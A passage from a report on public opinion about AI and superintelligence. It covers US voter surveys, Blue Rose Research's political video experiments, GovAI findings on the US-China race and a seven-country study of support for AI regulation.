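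AI may not stay a low priority for voters. It ranked only 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's surveys, but it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, and five months later anger about data centres helped to decide the midterms.

### Experiments on messages, and polls abroad

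No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see the inevitability, abundance and race claims and then measured whether they accepted superintelligence. The polls above can show how many people hold each view, but not how much the industry's messages influenced those views.

Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose Research ran experiments on more than a thousand political videos and found that populist ones about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One warned that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then told viewers that "what happens next is a choice" and offered a plan to guarantee their jobs, healthcare and homes. In effect, it presented the technology as inevitable but its terms as something people could still choose. But the firm measured how viewers felt about a party, so the result doesn't show whether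 the message made them more or less willing to let anyone build superintelligence.

GovAI (2019), an AI governance research centre, concluded that communicating the dangers of an arms race between the United States and China requires explaining the policy trade-offs. It also found that Americans saw potential for the two countries to cooperate on some of the problems AI causes. Both findings are consistent with the 2026 polls, in which people want America both to lead and to be careful until they have to choose between the two. However, the findings date from well before ChatGPT, when few people had used anything like today's AI.

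Nearly all of this polling is American, which is a serious gap when the question is whether humanity should build superintelligence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries, but it is about regulating AI in general. Support for regulation was strongest in China, Britain and the United States, a little weaker in Germany and Brazil, and weakest in South Africa and India, where it was still substantial. People who thought AI was very risky and people who knew more about it were more supportive, which fits the American results for high scorers.

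The researchers also ran an experiment in which they varied the features of proposed regulations and asked people which they preferred. In China, Germany, Britain and the United States, people preferred giving authority to the government rather than companies. The result doesn't support the idea that the Chinese public is impatient to race while Americans hesitate. It is weaker evidence about what China will do, because its leaders don't have to win elections and Chinese respondents may be reluctant to tell a pollster they don't want the government in charge.
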